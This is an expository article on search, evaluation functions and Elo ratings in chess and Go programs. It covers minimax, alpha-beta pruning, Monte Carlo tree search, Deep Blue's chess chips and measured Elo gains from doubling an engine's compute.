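# Computation versus domain knowledge in game-playing AI: search, language models and human-designed methods

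## Background: game trees, evaluation and Elo ratings

Since the late 1940s, most designs for programs that play chess-like games have had two parts: a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking any further. Both use the same limited thinking time, so a designer can have the program examine many positions quickly or fewer positions more carefully. A better evaluation nearly always takes longer to compute, so it improves play only if its benefit outweighs the loss from examining fewer positions.

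The mathematician Claude Shannon described two kinds of chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any computer had played a full game. His "type A" program searches every legal move, every reply, and so on to a fixed depth. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so three moves by each side lead to roughly a billion positions. Even at one microsecond per position, which was very optimistic for 1950, choosing a move would take more than 16 minutes. His "type B" program discards most moves early and follows forcing moves, such as checks and captures, much further. This is closer to how people play. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, one of them considered 44 positions.

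### Game trees and minimax

A game tree shows the possible sequences of moves from a given position. Each position in the tree is a node, and the starting position is the root. Each legal move by either player leads to a new node, and the nodes where the look-ahead stops are the leaves. A ply is one move by one player.

Aske Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020) gives a game tree two plies deep that is small enough to work by hand. The program has three possible moves (A, B and C in the table below), and the opponent has three replies to each. Each of the nine leaves has a score, and higher scores are better for the program.

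| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The calculation runs backwards from the leaves. If the program plays A, a competent opponent will choose the reply that leaves a score of 1, so A is worth 1 even though another reply leads to a 6. By the same reasoning, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. The program therefore plays B, and the value of the root is 2. A program that averaged the leaves would wrongly choose C, which averages 4 against 3 for each of the other moves, and the opponent could then reply with the move that leaves only 1.

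Programmers call this procedure minimax because it takes the minimum wherever the opponent moves and the maximum wherever the program moves. A deeper tree repeats the alternation. Deeper trees are hard to search because a tree with *w* moves in every position and a look-ahead of *d* plies has *w* to the power *d* leaves. That is 9 in the table, but about 729 million for six plies of chess at 30 moves per position. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer from fewer leaves by skipping moves that provably cannot change the choice at the root. Monte Carlo tree search does not use a fixed depth and instead grows the tree one simulation at a time.

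### Scoring a position

Minimax would not have to estimate the value of positions if it could search every line to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. Researchers came close to this for checkers, which has about 10^18 positions. Plaat reports that months of computing over all the relevant lines proved that perfect play by both sides gives a draw.

Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, is at the opposite extreme. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. A program that uses this rule can play perfectly by looking only one move ahead.

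Chess has no such rule, and its tree is far too large to finish, so a chess program has to stop somewhere and estimate. Shannon offered a formula as an illustration, and its terms fall into three groups:

score = material − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × mobility

Each term is White's figure minus Black's. For material, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. Weak pawns are those that are doubled, backward or isolated, and mobility is the number of legal moves a side has. If White is a knight ahead but has two more isolated pawns than Black and ten fewer legal moves, the pawns and the mobility each subtract 1, and the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, about the value of a pawn. Shannon described the weights for weak pawns and mobility as rough estimates.

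A formula like this does not account for upcoming moves. If White captures a queen and Black can recapture on the next move, the count puts White nine points ahead for one ply. Shannon proposed applying the formula only in quiet positions and using search to play out the exchanges, which makes even a crude evaluation usable. Plaat describes how programmers often tune their evaluation functions for speed, even if that makes them less accurate. They can do this because the search corrects some of the errors, and a faster evaluation lets it examine more positions.

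### What "brute force" means

Brute-force search gets its strength from examining very many positions, using little computation to judge each one. It need not be exhaustive, although people often use the term as if it were. Shannon applied the term to his own selective design, the type B program, which he thought still relied too much on calculation and too little on analysis of the position.

Chess programs do not search every line to its finish, except late in the game, when few possibilities remain. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 possible lines from the opening position. Many lines reach the same position, so the number of distinct positions is much smaller, about 10^43 by his estimate (more recent estimates are higher). Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, can search over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware. At that rate, visiting each of 10^43 positions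 once would take around 6 × 10^26 years. A proof of the game's result under perfect play could skip a large share of these positions, as the proof for checkers did, but engines with only a few minutes to play do not attempt such a proof.

Modern engines do not search every move to the full depth they reach. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* places most of today's programs nearer to type A than to type B, with some of type B's selectivity. Brute force is therefore a matter of degree, and it is useful to compare programs by how many positions they examine.

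### Written knowledge, learned knowledge and computation

A program's strength can come from three separate sources, which accounts of strong programs often conflate. People can write knowledge about a game into the program, as Shannon did when he made a queen worth nine pawns. A program can also acquire knowledge from data, by adjusting its parameters until they fit a large collection of positions or game results. The third source is inference compute, the computation the program uses while choosing a move. Learning also takes computation, often a great deal, but this training compute is used before the game starts and doesn't count against the program's clock.

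Programmers were combining hand-written and learned knowledge almost from the start of game-playing AI. Arthur Samuel, who began a checkers program in 1949, chose the features of its evaluation function himself and had the program adjust their weights.

Stockfish can fairly be called both a brute-force engine and a neural-network engine, because it combines fast search with learned knowledge. Its evaluation was hand-written until August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network, known as NNUE, that could score positions within the same alpha-beta search. Training for version 18 used more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from another engine, Lc0. For version 19, also from 2026, the developers report hundreds of billions of training positions. People still contribute chess knowledge by designing the network's inputs. Version 18, for example, added features that mark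 which pieces are under threat.

If a fast program with a learned evaluation defeats a slow one full of human advice, the result alone doesn't show whether the speed or the learning was responsible. A claim that "computation beat knowledge" therefore needs a comparison that holds one of them fixed.

Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, can be used to play games in two ways. The model can read a description of the position and choose the move itself, in which case it runs on every turn and relies on what it learned about the game in training. Or it can write a program before play begins, perhaps one with an ordinary search and evaluation function, and the program then plays without the model.

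### Elo ratings

Comparing such different designs takes a common measure of strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating. The physicist Arpad Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, set out the system he had begun to develop for the United States Chess Federation in 1959. It turns a difference between two ratings into an expected score, meaning the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated *d* points above the opponent:

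expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.76, because 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316 and 1/1.316 is about 0.76.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Points won per point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54% | 1.2 |
| 70 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 120 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |

Elo himself used a slightly different curve. He assumed that a player's performances are normally distributed around an average, and derived a table of expected scores from that assumption. The World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), still uses a table of this kind to rate players, in which a 120-point lead gives an expected score of 66%. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives the formula above as a close approximation to the tables.

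Different mixes of wins, draws and losses can produce the same expected score. A 76% score over 100 games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, and the second pattern is far more typical of strong engines. Small differences also take many games to detect. If two equal players meet 100 times and never draw, luck alone will typically move the result by about five points either way, or about 35 Elo. Draws reduce this noise, but a claimed gain of 10 Elo still needs thousands of games to support it.

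### Why ratings from different lists do not match

The Elo scale has no fixed zero. Elo placed strong amateurs around 2000 because chess players were used to such numbers, and he noted that other numbers would have worked equally well. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Ratings summarise results within one pool of players, so ratings from two pools that never play each other cannot be meaningfully compared.

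The same engine can have very different ratings on different lists. The Computer Chess Index (2026), an enthusiasts' project, rates engines from its own controlled matches and also enters some of them as bots on Lichess, a free chess site. One Stockfish 18 bot had a blitz rating of 3582 on the project's list and 2981 on Lichess. A bot that plays random legal moves had 0 on the project's list and 446 on Lichess. Subtracting a constant cannot reconcile the two scales, because the gap between the bots is 3,582 points on the project's list and 2,535 on Lichess. In the project's provisional conversion, 100 of its own points equal about 55 on Lichess. The maintainers have not adopted this conversion, and there is some reason not to, since it would give the random mover a Lichess rating of 987 instead of 446.

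Measured rating gains depend on thinking time, even when the engines and the organisers stay the same. Between version 11 in January 2020 and version 18 in January 2026, Stockfish gained 395 points on the Computer Chess Index's list for short games and 225 on its list for the longest games. Elo per doubling, the rating a program gains from twice the speed or twice the time, also depends on where and how it is measured.

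Elo ratings also depend on the statistical method used to calculate them. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Larry Kaufman compared two engine rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, that roughly agree near 3500. For engines at the level of strong amateurs, most CCRL ratings were perhaps 200 to 250 points higher, which he attributed to the lists' different rating software.

A given rating gap also corresponds to slightly different results in human and engine games. The statistician Arthur Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. The formula was broadly accurate for both, though it ignores the advantage of moving first, which is worth 35 to 39 points. The remaining errors were that human underdogs scored somewhat better than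 their ratings implied and engine underdogs somewhat worse.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates machines overtaking people to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings and the highest human rating was 2851. The two ratings come from different pools, and computer rating lists differ by 200 points on the same engines, so a 51-point margin is too small to establish the exact year.

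## How a search turns computation into better moves

Extra computation improves play mainly by letting a program look further ahead before it has to rely on its evaluation function. The extra depth depends on how many positions the search can skip without missing something important.

### Alpha-beta on a small tree

In the small tree from the previous section, the program could play A, B or C, and the opponent had three replies to each. Minimax needed all nine scores to choose B, but alpha-beta search makes the same choice with fewer. Suppose it examines B first, then A and C.

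| Move | Scores examined | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3, 4, 2 | The opponent would choose the 2, so B is worth 2 |
| A | 6 | A could still turn out better than B |
| A | 1 | A is worth at most 1, so the search skips the third reply |
| C | 1 | C is worth at most 1, so the search skips the other two replies |

The search has examined six leaves and skipped three. The skipped scores are 2, 6 and 5, but the choice would be the same whatever they were. If they were higher, the opponent would still pick the reply that leaves 1, and lower scores could only make A and C worse. The program therefore rejects moves without calculating exactly how bad they are.

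Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, which is 2 once it has examined B. Beta is the lowest score to which the opponent can already hold the program, and it is used in deeper trees. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an example three plies deep. The opponent's first reply holds the program to 5. After the second reply, the first continuation the search tries is worth 6 to the program. The opponent would therefore never choose the second reply, so the search skips its remaining continuations.

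The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the search takes A, B and C in alphabetical order, it examines seven leaves. If it starts with B and always tries the opponent's best reply to A and C first, it needs only five. In the worst order it examines all nine.

### How much depth a doubling buys

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that a program needs only one refutation to reject a bad move, but must check every answer to that refutation to confirm it. The general saving follows from this, because with ideal ordering the search alternates between levels where it tries one move and levels where it tries all *b* moves. Multiplying *b* × 1 × *b* × 1 and so on over *d* plies gives about *b*^(*d*/2) leaves, instead of the *b*^*d* that minimax needs.

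Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved the exact minimum in 1975. For an even depth it is:

leaves = 2 × *b*^(*d*/2) − 1

The formula counts the leaves needed to prove two things. To show that the program can get at least a certain score, the search fixes one move at each of the program's turns and tries every reply, which takes *b*^(*d*/2) leaves. To show that the program can get no more, the search fixes one reply at each of the opponent's turns and tries every move for the program, which takes the same number. The leaf reached by best play on both sides is in both sets, so the formula subtracts one. With three moves per position and two plies, the total is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, as in the small tree.

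Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average by Marsland's figure, a little above Shannon's 30.

| Depth in plies | Leaves with minimax | Leaves with ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 3.7 billion |

Two more plies multiply the right-hand column by about 35, so one ply multiplies it by √35, or about 5.9, which is the effective branching factor. If doubling the nodes adds *x* plies, then 5.9^*x* = 2, and *x* = log 2 / log 5.9, or about 0.39. Plain minimax would gain half as much. Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of computation. Each doubling adds the same 0.4 ply, and a program a thousand times faster searches only about four plies deeper.

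Real programs cannot order moves perfectly, because a program that always knew the best move would not need to search. They rely on rules of thumb, such as trying captures first (starting with the most valuable piece) or trying a move that has just refuted a similar line. Most also search to one ply, then two, then three, and use each result to order the moves for the next search. With a branching factor of six, the shallower searches together take only about 20% as much computation as the last one. Several programmers have reported search trees within 50% of the ideal size.

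### Reductions and pruning in modern engines

Alpha-beta skips only moves that provably cannot matter, but modern engines also spend less computation on moves that probably don't. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions* describes one such technique, in which an engine typically searches the first three or four moves in a position to full depth. If none of them is good enough to end the search of that position, the engine searches many of the remaining moves less deeply. If one of these scores unexpectedly well, the engine searches it again at greater depth. The technique had existed for years but became popular in 2005, after the open-source engines Fruit and Glaurung used it. It can often bring the effective branching factor below 2.

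Another technique, null-move pruning, lets one side pass. If that side's position still looks good enough to cause a cut-off, the engine assumes that a real move would also cause one, and skips the position. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving.

Stockfish's *Useful data* includes the developers' measurements of how many nodes each version of the engine needs to reach a given depth from the starting position. Stockfish 18 needs about 495 million nodes to reach depth 50, so each ply multiplies the node count by 1.49 on average. Between depths 30 and 50, the factor is only about 1.23. Doubling the nodes therefore adds about 1.7 plies at the overall average and 3.4 plies at the greater depths. Stockfish 11, six years older, needed 122 billion nodes to reach depth 50, about 245 times as many.

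These plies are not equivalent to those in the table above, because a modern engine at "depth 50" has searched most lines to much less than 50 plies. With 35 moves in every position, even an ideally ordered alpha-beta search would have about 8 × 10^38 leaves at 50 plies, roughly 10^30 times the number of nodes Stockfish visits. Some of the difference comes from recognising positions already reached by a different move order, but most comes from the engine's estimates of which moves are worth searching. Node counts also do not measure strength, since Stockfish 17 reaches depth 50 with 423 million nodes, fewer than the newer version 18. The measurements come from a single starting position, so the exact factors would differ elsewhere.

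### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search also builds a tree from the current position, but it chooses where to search next after every simulation. For each move, it records how many simulations have passed through that move and their average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Each simulation has four stages.

The first is selection. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of:

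average result + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of simulations through the position, *n* is the number through the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. The table shows a position after 100 simulations, with *c* = 1.

| Move | Simulations | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
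| P | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Q | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| R | 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program selects R, the move with the worst results so far, because ten simulations are weak evidence against it. It then applies the formula again in the position after R, this time scoring results from the opponent's point of view, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position with an untried move. In the expansion stage, it adds that move to the tree. In the evaluation stage, early programs played random moves from there to the end of the game, while later ones use a neural network to evaluate the position instead. In the backup stage, the program updates the counts and averages along the path it took. If the simulation was a loss, R now has 11 simulations and an average of 0.36. After three more losses in a row, its total would drop to 0.86, and the program would select Q for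 the next simulation. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most simulations.

Given more time, alpha-beta searches deeper in every line that survives pruning, but it gets the full benefit only when it completes the next depth. Monte Carlo tree search can stop after any simulation, and it gives most of its extra simulations to the moves with the best results so far, so it searches some lines much more deeply than others.

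Monte Carlo tree search also backs up averages, which would favour the wrong move in the small tree. The search corrects this over time, because more and more simulations go to the opponent's best reply and pull the average down. Until then, the average can hide a single strong reply among many weak ones, a serious weakness in chess, where one move often refutes a plan.

Go is a board game with about 250 legal moves per position. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, the effective branching factor would be about 16, so doubling the computation would deepen the search by only a quarter of a ply. Plaat recalls that generations of researchers had learned to examine every move, in case a harmless-looking one hid a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, an averaging method introduced in 2006, deliberately left some moves unexamined and still played Go much better than minimax.

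### How full-width search won in chess

A full-width search, Shannon's type A, considers every legal move in each position, except those that alpha-beta can safely skip. Shannon preferred the selective type B because he didn't want a machine to waste time on "totally pointless variations" (quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Type B Strategy*). This was a reasonable view given the computers of 1950 and the lack of alpha-beta.

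Two programs from the 1950s offer an early comparison of the type A and type B approaches. According to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a type A program on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos took 12 minutes to search four plies of simplified chess on a 6×6 board, and could beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched four plies of full chess in 8 minutes and played like a passable amateur. The IBM machine was faster, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the approach.

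Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM machine considered only seven moves in each position, or 7^4 = 2,401 lines over four plies. With ideal ordering, alpha-beta could have covered all 35 moves to the same depth by examining 2,449 lines. Bernstein's program therefore risked missing good moves to save about as much computation as alpha-beta could, at best, have saved without that risk. The computer scientist John McCarthy had recommended alpha-beta to Bernstein in 1956 but had not convinced him.

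Selective programs failed mainly because they discarded good moves. Marsland cites a warning from David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote Northwestern University's Chess 4.5, that a selective search can exclude a key move early in the tree. If a program keeps the right move 95% of the time at each ply, and its errors are independent, it keeps all the right moves in a six-ply line only about 74% of the time.

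According to Hsu, Chess 4.5 first showed in the late 1970s that emphasising hardware speed might work better than imitating human thought. He calls all later chess machines clones of it in one way or another. Cray Blitz, which won the 1983 world computer championship, at first discarded some moves to save time, but according to *Computer Chess and Search* the time saved was often not worth the risk. A faster computer let its programmers stop discarding moves while keeping much of the program's time-consuming chess knowledge.

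Joe Condon and Ken Thompson built Belle at Bell Laboratories, using special-purpose circuits to carry out the search. In the early 1980s it became the first machine to play at national master level. Hsu's later chips kept its basic method of generating moves. Each piece of the side to move sends signals along its lines of attack, and the circuits pick out the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reaches. A second signal travels back from that piece to find its least valuable attacker. The circuits therefore generate a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn, which is a good order for alpha-beta.

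When Hsu's team designed Deep Thought in the late 1980s, one of Hsu's goals was to see what would happen if a Belle-class machine ran about a thousand times faster. At an effective branching factor of about six, that speed would let it search roughly four plies deeper. In 1988 Deep Thought rated above 2650 on the US scale over 25 consecutive games, which won the team a prize for grandmaster-level play. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997.

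### The chess knowledge in Deep Blue

Deep Blue, often treated as the standard example of brute force, combined a full-width search with the selective extensions that Shannon had wanted from type B programs. The 1997 machine had 30 processors controlling 480 chess chips. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and the whole system sustained about 200 million. In a 12-ply search, software handled the first eight plies, and the chips handled the last four and the exchanges that followed. The software examined less than 1% of the positions, so the team could make it as selective as they liked without slowing the machine down. It extended forcing lines, in which one side has little choice, to about 40 plies.

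Deep Blue's chips held a great deal of chess knowledge. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov in 1996, when he found its weaknesses after four even games and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough. For the rematch, the team put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible onto the chip and made speed the second priority. They could have made the system two to four times faster with more software work, but they spent the effort on chess knowledge.

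The evaluation had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part took one clock cycle and covered the largest and simplest terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. The slow part took 11 cycles, and its circuits filled nearly half of the chip's core. It scored features such as pins, passed pawns, trapped pieces and control of squares. Before castling, for example, it rated the king's safety on the left, on the right and in the centre, and weighted the three ratings partly by how easily the king could castle. Only about 15% of positions in a deep search needed the slow evaluation, so the chip could include so much chess knowledge and still be fast. The team also used software to change the weights between games of the match.

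An accidental experiment in early 1997 gives some idea of how much the chip's design contributed to its strength apart from speed. A hardware bug and a reduced clock rate slowed a single chip to about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC. It still won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs. Hsu estimated its advantage at 200 rating points or more, with about 95% confidence. Since the speeds were similar, speed cannot explain the margin, but ten games are not enough to show how much came from the chip's evaluation and how much from other differences in its search.

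### What lies beyond the horizon

Any search that stops before the end of the game can miss what happens next. The worst cases occur when a program can delay a loss until just past the stopping point, because the search then treats the loss as avoided. Berliner (1973) called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending a search.

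*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes an example from Berliner's thesis in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop and nothing can save it. A program that looks three plies ahead finds that it can advance a pawn, let Black capture it, and then retreat the bishop. Black's next move would be a quiet pawn advance that traps the bishop, but the program searches beyond three plies only for captures, so it never examines that move. The line appears to lose a pawn instead of a bishop, so the program gives up the pawn. On the next move the bishop is still in danger, and the program finds another way to delay its loss, this time by giving up a rook for a less valuable piece.

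Searching deeper extends the horizon, but a program can still miss a loss that lies beyond it. In Marsland's example, Black is bound to lose the queen to a bishop but can block the bishop's path with four pawns in turn, each of which the bishop captures. The blocks and captures take eight plies, so even an eight-ply search may wrongly evaluate the line as losing four pawns but saving the queen.

Continuing the search until a position is quiet, as Shannon had proposed, improves play far more than the extra computation would suggest. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, a program with this quiescence search played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. The quiescence search usually multiplied the number of positions by two to four, while four more plies could have multiplied it by up to a thousand. Quiescence search still misses quiet threats such as the pawn advance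 in Berliner's example.

Human players learned to exploit the effect. In 1983 Friedel drew a lost endgame against a popular chess computer by declining to capture a doomed knight. The computer gave up pawns to postpone losing the knight. He also showed an endgame that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the time sacrificed four pawns to keep the rook, and so only drew. When he republished the article in 2020, he wanted readers to see a program make this mistake, but the chess engine on the web page won the endgame even with a thousandth of a second per move.

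## How many Elo points a doubling of speed is worth

Testers usually measure the effect of speed by playing an engine against a copy of itself that has half the time. If the copy with more time scores 60%, the doubling is worth 70 points under the Elo formula. Testers then repeat the match at two seconds a move against four, four against eight and so on, to plot rating against computation. Some fix the number of nodes per move instead of the time, so that the result doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware. The earliest experiments fixed the depth of the search.

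### A constant gain per doubling

The simplest model of the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

rating = *a* + *E* × log₂(compute)

*E* is the Elo per doubling, and *a* is the rating with one unit of compute. If *E* is constant, playing strength grows as a power of compute. This follows from the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model of paired contests behind the Elo formula. It gives every player a positive strength, and two players share the points in the ratio of their strengths. On the Elo scale a player's strength is 10^(rating/400), so each doubling multiplies it by 10^(*E*/400). A lead of 120 points corresponds to a ratio of two to one, so this factor equals 2^(*E*/120), and:

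strength = constant × compute^(*E*/120)

| Elo per doubling | Exponent | Points won per point lost with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 70 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 300 | 2.5 | about 310 |

If each doubling of speed adds 120 Elo points, strength is proportional to compute when measured as the expected ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, because perfect play limits how high a rating can go.

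### Experiments with fixed depth

Ken Thompson made the first self-play measurements with his chess machine Belle. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that Thompson's 1982 matches covered depths of 3 to 8 plies, and that each extra ply gained 246 Elo points on average. Condon and Thompson then tested 4 to 9 plies and found a gain of 217 points per ply. At an effective branching factor of about 5.9, searching one ply deeper takes 2.6 doublings of speed, so these gains come to roughly 85 to 95 points per doubling. Rating rose almost in a straight line with depth. This was a surprise because nearly everyone had expected extra search to become less useful. Several other programs gave similar results up to 1997.

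Heinz re-analysed all of these experiments and concluded that none had enough games to show a decline or rule one out. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. A 15–5 result converts to about 190 Elo points, but Heinz's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 480. He estimated that a match would need at least 1,000 games.

He therefore ran a larger experiment in which one copy of Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine, always searched one ply deeper than the other. *Self-play* (Haworth, 2002) gives the completed results, with 3,000 games in each match.

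| Depths | Deeper copy wins | Draws | Deeper copy loses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 |
| 10 v 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 |
| 11 v 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 |
| 12 v 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 |

Each gain is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Haworth calculated with more than 99.9% confidence that the deeper copy's score declined as search depth rose from 6 to 8 to 10 to 12 plies, and from 7 to 9 to 11. The deeper copy won less often and drew more often, but did not lose more often.

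Fritz pruned and extended its search as usual, so these depths are only nominal. If later plies took fewer doublings of computation than earlier ones, the gain per doubling fell less steeply than the table suggests. Adam Hair's matches with another engine, Houdini 2.0c, posted in the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, show how misleading nominal depth can be. With about 2,000 games per match, the gain fell from 256 points for the third ply to 87 for the seventeenth, but it jumped to 235 at the ninth. Houdini's programmer explained that the engine's search method changes at that depth.

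### Experiments with time and nodes

Doubling the time avoids this problem. *Doubling of time control*, by a tester who posts as fastgm, reports the most careful series of measurements. The engine Komodo 9.3 played matches of 3,000 games against itself, with one side given twice as much time as the other. The eight doublings ran from 10 seconds for the whole game up to 2,560, plus a small increment per move. They gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo points. The last match took about 5,700 hours of engine time, or eight months on one processor core, which is why so few measurements exist for long games.

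In figures that fastgm added later, every doubling increased Komodo's average search depth by 1.65 to 1.95 plies, with no downward trend. An extra ply was therefore worth about 80 Elo points in the fastest games and 27 in the slowest.

In 2021 Hippke measured a wider range with Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a hand-written evaluation. To estimate how strong it would have been on old computers, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts at 17.5 million nodes per move and halves the budget twelve times. Stockfish lost 1,399 Elo points in total. The individual steps are noisy (277 points for one, 86 for the next) because the matches had 100 games at the largest budgets and 1,000 in the lower half, so averages over four steps are more informative.

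| Nodes per move | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 24 |

Before running this experiment, Hippke had quoted a rule of thumb that a doubling is worth about 300 points with very little compute, about 30 after some ten doublings, and about 70 in between, where engines supposedly operate when they have minutes to think. The gains in the ladder shrink as the rule predicts, but they reach 70 points with much less compute than it suggests. Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 for good at about a million nodes, which Hippke's computer could search in a fraction of a second. With minutes to think, the engine would have been far into the range where a doubling adds little. Hippke later described the 70 points as forum wisdom that was "perhaps not the last word".

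The rule also fits some engines much better than others. Houdini 3 gained about 300 points when its budget rose from 2,000 to 4,000 nodes, as the rule predicts, but ten doublings later it was still gaining 79 points per doubling. According to the Stockfish developers, an older version of Stockfish gained 218 points (plus or minus 16) when its time rose from one minute per game to eight. That is about 73 points per doubling, which is close to the rule. *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* reports that gains levelled off at about 125 points per doubling for the engine Gaviota and 81 for Komodo.

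Marco Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021) covers the widest range, from one node per move to 256 million, with over 110,000 games. Meloni used Stockfish 13, which has a neural-network evaluation, and anchored the scale to Fruit, an older engine with a known rating on the Swedish list. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to beat Fruit, whose rating was close to Deep Blue's level. Above that, the curve gradually becomes almost flat. Meloni also reports that, at very high node counts, Stockfish's neural evaluation needed only a sixteenth of the nodes to match its old hand-written one, and that it was about 100 points stronger at 64 million nodes. A sixteenth of the nodes is four doublings fewer, so these figures imply about 25 points per doubling, almost the same as at the top of Hippke's ladder. Most of the games used under 500,000 nodes and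 only a few hundred used 256 million, so the estimates at the high end are rough.

Ed Schröder's *time odds matches* (2021) compares 11 engines at the same speeds. These are the gains for three of them:

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 s per move | 2 to 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
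| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Fruit's gain per doubling shows no clear decline over four doublings. The slowest matches had few games, so Stockfish 14's dip to 15 Elo and rise to 24 are probably noise, but the difference between the two engines is far too large to be noise. Stockfish 14 drew between 83% and 89% of its games, while Fruit drew between 36% and 44%.

Stronger engines do not always gain less from extra time. The Stockfish developers tested versions 7 to 15 with a 20% difference in time, at five seconds per game. From version 7 to version 11 the engine improved by more than 200 Elo points, but the gain from the extra time stayed at about 40. That gain fell only after version 12 introduced neural-network evaluation, and by version 15 it was about 25. Schröder also found that Stockfish 11, which has a hand-written evaluation, gained more from extra time than neural-network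 engines of similar strength.

### Draws and the choice of openings

A high draw rate pulls the score towards 50% even when one side plays much better. If 90% of the games are draws and the stronger side wins the rest, it scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 Elo points. Part of the flattening could therefore come from the way Elo converts results, even if extra time continues to improve the moves.

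The newest time-odds data from the Stockfish developers make it possible to separate the two. Stockfish 17 played with a fixed amount of time against Stockfish 14, which got up to eight times as much. The developers ran every match twice, once with balanced openings and once with openings that give White a clear advantage. The unbalanced openings produced more decisive games, and they were fair because each engine played both sides of each opening. Each match had about 72,000 games, which reduced the statistical error to around one Elo point.

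The developers also calculated a measure that ignores tied pairs of games. They paired games played from the same opening, divided the number of pairs one engine won by the number it lost (a 2–0 win counts double), and put the ratio on a logarithmic scale where 100 points means ten to one. The table gives Stockfish 14's gain per doubling by both measures.

| Stockfish 14's time per game | Elo, balanced | Elo, unbalanced | Pair measure, balanced | Pair measure, unbalanced |
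|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 s (average of two doublings) | 49 | 62 | 66 | 72 |
| 40 to 80 s | 26 | 59 | 61 | 57 |
| 60 to 240 s (average of two doublings) | 26 | 38 | 52 | 61 |
| 240 to 480 s | 12 | 42 | 53 | 48 |

The last doubling was worth 12 Elo points with balanced openings and 42 with unbalanced ones, although the engines and the time were identical. The pair measure was nearly the same for both sets of openings. Before this doubling, Stockfish 17 won about ten pairs for each one it lost, and afterwards it won about three. That is a large improvement for Stockfish 14, but it added few Elo points with balanced openings because 92% of those pairs were ties by then.

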